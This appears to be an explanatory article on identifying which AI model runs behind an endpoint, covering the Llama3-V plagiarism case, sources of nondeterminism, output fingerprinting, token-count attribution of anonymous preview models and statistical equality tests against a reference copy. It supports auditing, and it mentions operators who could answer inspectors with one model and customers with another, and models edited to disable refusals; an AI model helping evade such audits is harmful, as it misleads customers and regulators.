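# Identifying which AI model is deployed: output fingerprints, weight watermarks and query tests

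## What it means to identify a deployed model

Model identification means working out, from outside, which AI model is answering behind an interface. The company that runs the model (the operator) usually gives customers an endpoint, an address where they send text and get text back. The model's files stay on the operator's servers, so customers normally have to trust the operator's claim about which model is running. An auditor is someone who wants to check that claim. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has query access, also called black-box access.

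In 2024, outsiders traced a released model to a source that its developers had not credited. On 29 May, a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that reads images as well as text. Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model* reports the team's claim that $500 was enough to train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V. Within days, a user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, posted *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, accusing the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest. The two models had the same structure and, apart from renamed variables, the same configuration file. They also shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, including special symbols that the Chinese developers had only just defined.

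Those developers then ran a test that needed only questions and answers. They had trained their model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, to read characters on bamboo strips from China's Warring States period, using unpublished scans they had annotated themselves. On about 1,000 such images, it gave the same reading as Llama3-V 87% of the time, while every other pair of models tested agreed on none. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If their errors were independent, both would have misread about 46. Some images are hard for any reader, which increases the overlap, but the 87% agreement also implies that both models gave the same wrong answer on roughly 118 of the 182. When the developers added noise to a copy of their model, it scored almost exactly the same as Llama3-V.

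Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that the two students admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers and said they had taken the model down. Anyone could download Llama3-V while it was up, so its accusers could inspect its files as well as question the model. An auditor of a closed service can't inspect the files, but the bamboo test would still have worked because the developers had questions that no unrelated model had learned to answer.

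### Why one model gives different answers

A language model consists of an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and weights, the numbers that training produces. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

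The serving software samples a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). The temperature, $T$, is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 0.5, 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

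Because models sample their answers, two different answers to the same question are no evidence that they came from different models, and two matching answers are only weak evidence that they came from the same one. An auditor has to query repeatedly and compare distributions of answers. In practice, setting the temperature to 0 does not remove this difficulty, although in theory it should.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large Qwen3 model from Alibaba. The model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

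The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, which no single customer can see. A server that receives exactly the same batch again returns exactly the same result, so He rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. With routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers came out identical, so an operator can offer repeatable answers, though more slowly. In a separate speed test, those routines raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's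 *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, about 34% on average, for the serving program SGLang.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs, using 50 runs per configuration on three Nvidia processors and one from Huawei. For about 90% of the leading candidate tokens, the probability moved by less than 0.01%, and for about 1% it moved by as much as 5%. Nearly all the movement was in tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which the softmax formula explains. With two candidates, a small change in the score difference moves the probability by about that change times $p(1-p)$, so a change of 0.1 shifts a token at 0.5 by about 0.025 and a token at 0.99 by about 0.001. Larger batches produced more noise, while the choice of model or processor made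 little difference. Each model ran on a single processor, which Fu and colleagues regard as the best case, so a large commercial service may well be noisier.

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, but rounding can swap two that are nearly tied. This is a problem for the auditor because a probe (a query the auditor sends to identify the model) is most sensitive to a small change in the weights when two tokens are nearly tied, which is also when ordinary server noise disturbs it most.

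Other benign causes have larger effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares output stability under 12 runtime configurations and three number formats, and notes that users often can't control the hardware. Performance also varies between companies that host the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) finds these gaps consistent with differences in prompt templates, serving software and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run).

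Infrastructure faults can also make it look as if a provider has swapped its model. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded answers in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a compiler bug, could exclude the most probable token. Anthropic attributes all of these problems to infrastructure alone, but an outsider comparing answers from July and late August could easily have concluded that the model had changed.

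The operator can also change the answers by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message and usually hidden from the user. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were LLaMA, by Meta. Although their weights were unchanged, the models then gave their real names much less often when asked who they were.

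Providers sometimes openly let a second model answer requests sent to the first. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, describes an option for customers to rerun requests refused by the safety filters on another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. An auditor who has turned this option on can get answers from two models through one endpoint.

### Three questions and the people who ask them

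"Which model is this?" can mean three different things, and a test that settles one of them may be useless for the others.

The naming question is which of many known models is answering. Customers and competitors ask it about products whose makers do not disclose the underlying model. The auditor has a list of candidates and looks for the best match. If the true model is not on the list, a method that must always pick a name will pick a wrong one.

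The checking question concerns a single claim. The operator says that the endpoint runs model M, and the auditor wants to know whether it does. Cai and colleagues put this as a statistical hypothesis. Write $P_{spec}(y|x)$ for the probability that the claimed model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ for the probability at the endpoint. The operator is honest if

$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$$

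for every prompt that the auditor might send. Any model that an operator serves in place of the claimed one is a substitute, and their list of substitutes runs from an entirely different model, through a smaller one of the same family, to a quantized or fine-tuned version of the right one (fine-tuning is further training on new data). The last two are hard to catch because they answer almost as the original does.

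The equation is too strict if taken literally, because rounding alone breaks it on an honest server. It also compares behaviour, while the operator's claim is about weights, so a new system prompt breaks the equality even though the weights stay the same. Conversely, a substitute that differs only on prompts the auditor never tries will pass. A usable test needs a tolerance, and the auditor has to decide in advance whether a quantized copy counts as the claimed model, which it does not if the customer has paid for full precision.

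Paying customers have the most obvious reason to check which model they are using. A provider can save a good deal of computing by selling access to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and serving one with 70 billion, and a scientist who publishes results from that endpoint may be describing the wrong model. Regulators need to check over a longer period, because a safety evaluation covers only the model that the evaluators tested, and the operator can replace that model the next day. The problem is hardest for companies or states that have inspected a rival's model under an agreement and want to know that it is the one in service. The rival knows that someone is checking, controls everything behind the interface, and may gain a great deal by answering the inspector with one model and everybody else with another.

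The descent question is whether one model derives from another by fine-tuning, merging, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Llama3-V was one such case. A model can descend from another even if their weights differ, so a good test has to detect descent despite the difference. A fine-tuned copy of M should pass a test for descent from M, even though it should fail a check for M itself.

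Questions about descent come mostly from model makers. Xu and colleagues give two reasons for asking, breaches of open licences and leaks. In their example of a leak, an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face in January 2024 under the name miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal model Mistral had shared with early-access customers, and that an employee of one of them had made it public.

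### False alarms and misses

A test can go wrong by flagging an endpoint that serves the advertised model, which is a false alarm, or by passing one that serves a substitute, which is a miss.

Suppose an auditor scores how far an endpoint's answers lie from those of a reference copy, meaning a copy or trusted deployment of the claimed model. The auditor tries the score on 100 endpoints known to be honest and 100 known to run a substitute, and raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold:

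| Threshold | False alarms (of 100 honest) | Misses (of 100 substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 |

At a threshold of 3, the false positive and false negative rates are both 6%. This equal error rate is useful for comparing methods, but testers can choose a different threshold. If 20 of the 1,000 endpoints in a market run a substitute model, a threshold of 3 catches about 19 of them but also flags about 59 endpoints that don't, so about three in four accusations are false. A tester who plans to accuse an operator publicly should use a stricter threshold or check each flagged endpoint with a different test.

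Another convention is to fix the false-alarm rate in advance and report the test's power, the share of substitutes it catches. Cai and colleagues do this with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Sending more queries averages out sampling noise, but it doesn't remove a consistent difference between the endpoint and the reference copy, such as a different kind of chip or a hidden system prompt. When there is such a difference, more queries make the auditor more certain that the two differ without showing why.

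### What the auditor holds

The tests an auditor can run depend on what the endpoint returns and how much control it gives over sampling. Every endpoint returns text. Some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, which carry much more information per query. Of the eleven providers Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned no log-probabilities, two returned the value for one token at each step, and five returned the top 5 or top 20. By then, several large providers had restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full set of scores. Control over sampling also varies. Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets a non-default temperature, so an auditor cannot make it return its most probable answer.

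A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour or weights that sets it apart from other models and that nobody put there on purpose. A weight watermark is a signal that the maker deliberately added to the weights. A trigger pair is a secret question and the unusual answer that only the marked or targeted model should give. Xu and colleagues also use "fingerprint" for planted marks, as much of the literature now does, but the difference matters to an auditor because the maker has to plant a mark before releasing the model, while a fingerprint can be sought afterwards. Watermarks in generated text, which are meant to trace the text, are less useful here because one operator may apply the same mark to the output of several models.

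The holdings in the table can be combined, and most practical tests use at least two of them.

| The auditor holds | Kind of test it allows |
|---|---|
| Text answers only | Match style, habits and replies to chosen probes against those of known models |
| Log-probabilities | Compare token probabilities with a reference copy, or with the same endpoint at an earlier date |
| A reference copy | Test statistically whether endpoint and copy answer with the same distribution |
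| A planted secret | Send the trigger question, or search the outputs for the watermark |
| The weights | Compare the numbers, configuration and tokenizer directly, as in the Llama3-V case |
| The operator's cooperation | Check a cryptographic proof, or an attestation (a signed statement by secure hardware about what it has loaded), against a commitment (a short published value that binds the operator to one set of weights) |

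## Naming an unknown model from its answers

Asking a model what it is can reveal its family and developer, but not reliably its size or quantization. Cai and colleagues tested four open models, from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, and copies of them quantized to 8 bits. They asked each one 500 times who it was and who had developed it. The replies gave at most a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When the researchers asked for the number of parameters or the quantization, fewer than 5% of the replies were right, and many were refusals or invented figures. A customer who pays for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters therefore can't rely on the model's own replies to detect a smaller or quantized Llama.

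Even the family name a model gives is unreliable, as Cai and colleagues showed with their LLaMA system prompt. Some replies still revealed the model's real origin, for example by insisting that Mistral AI had trained it, "not Meta AI". Persistent questioning doesn't help much. In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) had one language model question the target while a second scored how much each reply revealed. This procedure found the right model 31.6% of the time and never identified a Qwen model. Models also misidentify themselves without being told to. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) mentions copies of Zhipu AI's GLM models that called themselves Claude when users ran them locally.

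### From probes to a name

More reliable methods compare the way models answer other questions. They differ in detail but follow the same steps:

1. Choose the probes. A good probe draws different answers from different models, and similar answers from one model under different settings.
2. Collect the answers, usually several per probe, because the model samples them.
3. Turn the answers into features, meaning numbers that a program can compare. One feature might be how often a certain word appears.
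4. Compare the features with a library of features from known models, and find the closest match.
5. Decide whether the match is close enough to give a name, or whether the answer should be "none of these".

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, use eight carefully chosen queries. Bhardwaj and Mishra describe the choice mathematically. Let $d$ be a measure of the distance between two answers, and let $M_s(q)$ be the answer of model $M$ to query $q$ under settings $s$, such as a particular system prompt and temperature. The best queries make the first of these averages large and the second small:

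$$\mathbb{E}_{M \neq M'}\left[d(M(q), M'(q))\right] \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s, s'}\left[d(M_s(q), M_{s'}(q))\right]$$

A separate language model then converts the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A neural network, trained to group answers from the same model, compares the result with a stored template for each known model and picks the nearest. Pasquini and colleagues report over 95% accuracy on 42 model versions, including when the application had an unknown system prompt or added retrieved documents to the question.

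Bhardwaj and Mishra got a lower figure when they ran LLMmap with 60 system prompts of their own. The tool identified the right model 74.8% of the time with eight queries and 71.8% with one, so the other seven added little. This result and the higher one come from different test sets, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that an auditor's accuracy will depend on the application.

### Style

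A second approach identifies a model from its answers to ordinary prompts. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on the answers. It traced 97.1% of new answers to the right assistant, where guessing would get 20%. Shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered the accuracy, which means much of the signal is in word choice and little in word order. The method was less accurate at telling apart four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, scoring 59.8% where guessing would get 25%.

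Classifiers that identify models from their answers cannot reliably tell a model from its quantized copy. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training texts per version. They tried two kinds of quantization and four kinds of classifier, and all 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gets 50%. With about 2,000 test texts in each comparison, chance alone would produce a spread of that size. They cite accuracies of about 98% when the same kind of classifier distinguishes different models, and about 80% when it distinguishes large and small models of one series. The failure may not matter to an auditor who only wants to name the model, since a quantized copy keeps the original's style, but it means the method cannot show whether a customer is getting full precision.

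Bhardwaj and Mishra took a weighted average of the probabilities from LLMmap, which uses chosen probes, and from a style classifier. With ten answers, LLMmap scored 74.4%, the style classifier 79.4% and the combination 86.5%, so the two methods seem to make partly different mistakes.

Most people use a model inside a product such as a customer-service chatbot, where a hidden system prompt shapes its style. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether the underlying model can still be identified. Their "detective" model held ordinary conversations with chatbots built from six base models and 40 system prompts, on 70 topics such as customer support and negotiation. A simple classifier, using word and character frequencies, punctuation and reply length, identified the base model with 98% accuracy after a few turns. It even distinguished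 the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 95% of the time.

Those figures come from cross-validation within a single set of conversations, so the classifier had probably seen the test conversations' system prompts in training. They also apply only to a choice among six models. White and colleagues also collected conversations from five airline chatbots, but they couldn't verify which model each one used, because the airlines don't disclose it.

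They could still test whether two conversations came from the same chatbot, which doesn't require a library entry for either one. On the airline data, after removing the opening turn and details such as carrier names and destinations, their program scored an AUC of 0.867. AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher similarity score to a randomly chosen matching pair than to a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor can use such a test to link two deployments even if they can't name the model behind either.

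### One-word answers

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, shortened the answers to a single word. Language models asked for a random number give some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. When asked for one between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

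Bruckner used ten such tasks, including a random letter, a favourite colour, a random city and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 combinations of task and language, which the paper calls cells. Bruckner tested 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. Each model received each cell's prompt 30 times (15 for expensive models) at temperature 1, with a system prompt telling it to answer in one word. Software then removed punctuation and capital letters and converted Chinese and Arabic numerals, so that answers differing only in format counted as the same. The whole survey used 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

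The fingerprint of a model is the set of its 40 answer distributions. To compare two models on one cell, Bruckner uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ lie from their average, $A = (P+Q)/2$:

$$JSD(P \parallel Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{A_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{A_i}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

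Suppose one model answers 47 with probability 0.8 and 42 with probability 0.2, and another does the reverse. The average distribution gives each number a probability of 0.5. The first sum is $0.8 \log_2(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \log_2(0.2/0.5)$, or 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278. The second sum is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.278 bits.

In Bruckner's data, the median divergence on one cell was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models. A value of 0.278 falls between these medians and could belong to either group. The same-model median is above zero because small samples differ by chance. If the first model in the example gave 47 in 13 of 15 answers on one occasion and in 10 of 15 on another, the two samples would diverge by 0.041 even though the model had not changed. Different models can also be mistaken for the same one. In nearly a third of all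 cells a model gave the same answer every time, so two different models that both always say 42 have a divergence of zero on that cell.

Averaging over many cells reduces both problems, since two models that share a favourite number may not share a favourite animal in Russian. Over the full set of cells, the median distance was 0.140 for the same model and 0.463 for different models. The equal error rate fell accordingly:

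| Cells used | Queries, at 15 per cell | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight cells. An audit with 16 cells costs a few cents even for the most expensive models, so an auditor could repeat it every day.

Bruckner measured the 7.3% under favourable conditions. The answers in each same-model comparison were collected over the same period and through the same mix of hosts. When the reference came from one hosting company and the test answers from another, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner also set the system prompt for every query, which an auditor of a finished chatbot can't do.

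An equal error rate applies to checking a single claim about which model is deployed. Naming an unknown model is harder because the auditor compares the endpoint with every model in the library. At the threshold that gives an equal error rate of 7.3%, an endpoint would on average also match about 12 of the 164 other models. The auditor can choose the closest match, but several models may be nearly as close.

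Bruckner tested whether a model's family could be identified from its answers. The test removed one model at a time from the library, found its nearest neighbour among the rest and assigned it to that neighbour's family. This gave the right family for 59.5% of models, against 18.4% by chance. Results varied widely between families. The test assigned ten of the 12 GLM models to GLM, and no other models, but only six of the 11 Gemini models to Gemini. Heavy later training can overwrite family resemblance, but the resemblance can still be informative when the developer has said nothing. For example, one endpoint was sold as a vendor's own model, but its answers were indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

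### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and operators often hide it. The visible answer then depends on the hidden reasoning as well as on the question, so the distribution of answers can differ from the one the model gives when it answers directly. A library of direct answers is therefore not a reliable reference for identifying a model that reasons first.

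For this reason Bruckner excluded every model whose reasoning users can't switch off, including OpenAI's o-series. Some other endpoints accepted the instruction to switch it off but ignored it. Bruckner also excluded a few flagship chat endpoints that showed no reasoning but used 40 to 60 tokens to produce one word, since an outsider can't tell what the extra tokens were for. The 7.3% error rate therefore doesn't cover some of the models that auditors would most like to identify. In principle an auditor could build a second library from answers given after reasoning. Bruckner suggests this as future work and treats it as a different measurement, which would need a larger token budget and its own error rates.

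### When the model is not in the library

So far, nearly every accuracy figure has come from a closed library, where the true model is always one of the candidates. When it isn't, a test may still name one of them. Of the 17 models from assorted vendors that Bruckner labelled "other", the test identified only one as "other" and assigned the remaining 16 to listed families, although a few of those do descend from a listed family.

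In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) present a method for regulators who have evaluated a model with one system prompt and want to know whether the same configuration is still running. They took 25 open models and varied the temperature, the system prompt and, for some, the quantization. They also included five models whose weights had been edited to disable refusals, for a total of 237 configurations.

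FLIPS asks a model for a sequence of 500 words, each chosen at random from a pair such as "car" and "sun". Models do this badly, and each departs from randomness in its own way. Richardeau and colleagues examined the probabilities behind the sequences and found that, for most word pairs, the two words were close to equally likely at fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps the model strongly favours one word, so the sequence depends more on its weights and settings than on random sampling. FLIPS converts the words to zeros and ones and calculates 57 statistics, most of them from a standard set of tests for random-number generators. The others include how often the sequence switches from one symbol to the other.

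A classifier then estimates the probability $p(k \mid x_i)$ that answer $x_i$ came from configuration $k$, and adds up the logarithms over all $N$ answers:

$$s_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(k \mid x_i)$$

The method picks the configuration with the highest total log probability. Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so many weak pieces of evidence can together support a confident choice.

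The first version of the paper reported 96.2% accuracy with eight queries, but that figure was wrong. Some of the statistics can't be calculated for every sequence, and the code filled each gap with the average for that sequence's own configuration, which revealed the right answer. Without this leak, the original method scored 24.6%. Richardeau and colleagues then redesigned it, and the current version reaches 60.1% with eight queries, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. A version of LLMmap retrained on the same configurations never exceeded 33.4%, which is unsurprising, since its designers wanted it to ignore changes of system prompt and temperature.

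FLIPS gets the base model wrong about 1% as often as random guessing would, and the system prompt wrong 25% as often. Without a system prompt, it recognised 97.7% of configurations at temperature 0.4 and 71.5% at temperature 1, where sampling adds more noise.

For the open-library test, the researchers removed 23 of the 237 configurations from the library and let the program answer "unseen". They set the threshold for that answer without examples of truly unknown configurations, by holding out known ones in turn and treating them as unknown. With 32 queries, the program flagged 41.1% of the unseen cases, and 22.9% of its flags were correct. Out of 1,000 tests, about 96 would involve an unseen configuration. The program would flag about 39 of these and give the other 57 or so a wrong name. It would also wrongly flag about 133 tests of configurations that were in the library.

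This test was hard because most of the unseen configurations closely resembled one in the library. In 90.9% of the unseen cases, the program picked a configuration that differed from the true one in a single respect, such as the system prompt. When the researchers required every unseen configuration to differ from all known ones in at least two respects, the AUC for spotting them rose from 0.69 to 0.85. An entirely new model might be even easier to recognise as new, but FLIPS did not test that case separately.

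Libraries also go out of date. The published LLMmap library covers 52 models, all from before July 2024, with hardly any from Chinese companies. Xi sent LLMmap's eight queries to two much newer models, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, three times each. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and query, the three answers were not all identical, and nothing in their format, refusals or stated names separated the two models. This is limited evidence against LLMmap, because LLMmap compares embeddings, which can stay close when the wording changes, and Xi reports no classifier trained on the new models. The test does show that an auditor can't use an old library to name a new model, and that reading the answers by eye is not an adequate replacement.

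### Anonymous preview models

Developers sometimes release a new model under a code name before announcing it. Xi counted 20 such releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026. These models are the hardest to identify with a library, because they are usually too new to be in one. One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. Users tried about 300 times to get it to reveal its identity and never got a credible answer. It would also have failed Bruckner's entry conditions, because its reasoning could not be turned off.

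Xi's protocol, published the same month, relies little on the model's answers. It starts from the technical details that OpenRouter lists for each model, using archived copies of the page where possible because the details can change after launch. Of the 422 models listed at the time, only 48 had the same maximum input length as Ox Alpha, and six of those also had the same maximum output length. Three of those six also had the same reasoning settings: Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3, and an entry called glm-latest.

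The next step uses token counts. An endpoint normally reports how many tokens each request contained, including any hidden system prompt. If endpoint $E$ has a hidden prompt $h_E$ and the user sends text $u$, the reported count is

$$n_E(u) = T(h_E) + T(u)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens that the model's tokenizer produces. If two endpoints use the same tokenizer, $T(u)$ cancels when the auditor subtracts one count from the other. The difference is then the same for every text, however long. Two different tokenizers may happen to agree on a short question, but they are unlikely to keep the same difference over long texts in two languages.

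Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's on every text. On short questions, three unrelated models' counts also differed from Ox Alpha's by a constant or nearly constant amount, which for one model was 75 tokens. That model was ruled out when longer texts were included, because its difference then ranged from 69 to 77. GLM-5.2 also passed the test because it has the same tokenizer as GLM-5.3, so token counts could identify only the model family, and the version came from the marketplace details.

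On 23 August, Xi's measurements pointed to the GLM-5.3 line. Questions about recent events, the part of the protocol closest to ordinary fingerprinting, had suggested an older model. On 26 August, Zhipu announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had not predicted the Flash variant, which has a new architecture but uses the old tokenizer. After the announcement, Xi repeated the token count on the public endpoint. A short question used 102 tokens on Ox Alpha and 27 on the public model. A long Chinese text used 198 and 123, so the difference was 75 tokens in both cases.

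This is a single blind success, and Xi documented it with dated files, not a prediction published in advance. Xi also studied ten earlier releases whose makers were already known, but only checked whether the listed details agreed with the official ones. The evidence also depends on the operator's honesty, since the operator supplies the technical details and often the token counts.

The protocol allows the answer "cannot attribute", unlike a classifier that always picks a name. Xi gave that answer for a model called Aurora, whose only recorded detail was an input limit of 128,000 tokens, which many models shared at the time. Big Pickle has been available anonymously on another platform since November 2025, and its listed input limit was consistent with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Xi had no access to usable token counts there, and so recorded both models as candidates, with low to medium confidence.

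## Checking a claimed model against a trusted copy

The naming methods often can't distinguish a model from its quantized copy. An auditor who holds a reference copy of the claimed model can run a more sensitive check. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to the reference copy, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

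*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) uses the same null hypothesis as Cai and colleagues, that the two distributions are equal, but only for prompts drawn from a distribution $\pi$ that the auditor chooses, such as programming questions or passages to continue. If $P$ is the reference copy's distribution of answers and $Q$ is the endpoint's, the hypothesis is that $P(y|x) = Q(y|x)$ for every answer $y$ and every prompt $x$ that $\pi$ can produce. The auditor raises an alarm if the collected answers would be very unlikely under this hypothesis. The reference copy and the endpoint must use the same temperature and maximum answer length, because changing either setting changes the distribution of answers.

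The test needs a measure of partial similarity between answers, because counting how often each complete answer appears would not work. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10²⁵⁵ different answers of 50 tokens, so two samples of a few hundred answers may have none in common even if the same model wrote them all.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token:

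$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

From these counts they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions:

$$MMD(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

The first average is taken over pairs of answers from the reference copy, the second over pairs from the endpoint, and the third over pairs with one answer from each. Suppose two reference answers agree at 30 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 32, and one answer from each at 28. The distance is then 30 + 32 − 2 × 28 = 6. If the two distributions were identical, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero.

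With this kernel, the distance depends only on how often each token $v$ appears at each position $i$:

$$MMD(P, Q) = \sum_{i}\sum_{v}\left(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\right)^2$$

The distance between two models would therefore be zero if each token appeared in each position equally often in both models' outputs, even if the models combined the tokens differently. Some other kernels can distinguish such models, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the Hamming kernel detected more of the altered models when samples were small.

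Two samples from one model also differ by chance, so the auditor has to find out how large a distance chance can produce. A permutation test does this in five steps:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint and the same number from the reference copy, which makes 250 answers per side.
2. Calculate the distance, comparing only answers to the same prompt.
3. Pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
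4. Find the share of random splits whose distance is at least as large as the original one. This share is the p-value.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05.

The method works because, if both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the labels "endpoint" and "reference" are arbitrary and the original split should look like any other. For their main results, Gao and colleagues instead repeatedly drew both sets from the reference copy and measured the distance between them. This requires more reference answers but can give the test more power.

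They tried the test on five open models from Meta and Mistral, asking each to continue short Wikipedia passages in five languages. The altered versions stored the weights at 4, 8 or 16 bits, or added a watermark to the text. With 250 answers from each version and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%. Power was much lower against the 16-bit versions, but few customers would object to those because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision. The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the models were fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia passages.

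These figures come from comparing tokens. Commercial endpoints often return only the decoded text, so an auditor has to compare characters, which makes detection harder. The power against several substitutes for Llama 3.1 8B then looked like this:

| Model served in place of Llama 3.1 8B | Power, comparing characters |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
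| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with watermarked text | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 7% |

The test's power against the 8-bit version is 7%, barely above the false-alarm rate, so it hardly distinguishes that version from the original. The median power of 77.4% covers both easy and hard cases, so an auditor who suspects 8-bit quantization shouldn't rely on that figure.

Cai and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran the test on 8-bit quantized versions of Llama models. For the smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, even when every answer came from the quantized version. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a power of 0.05 means the test flags the quantized version no more often than it flags the real model.

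An auditor can also deliberately make the test more tolerant. When Gao and colleagues checked commercial services, they accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights, so they tested each endpoint against both and failed it only if both tests rejected it. This controls the false-alarm rate but loses some statistical power. Each audit cost less than $1.

### Ranking each answer against the reference copy

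Model Equality Testing sends each prompt to the endpoint several times, which an operator may notice. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt only once, using prompts from real conversations between users and ChatGPT. To compensate for having a single answer, they draw 100 answers to each prompt from the reference copy, which they run themselves.

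The method first scores each answer by how unlikely it is under the reference copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the answer's token ranks. For an answer whose four tokens had ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2, the score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4, or about 0.45. Of five candidate scores, this one best separated a model from its altered versions.

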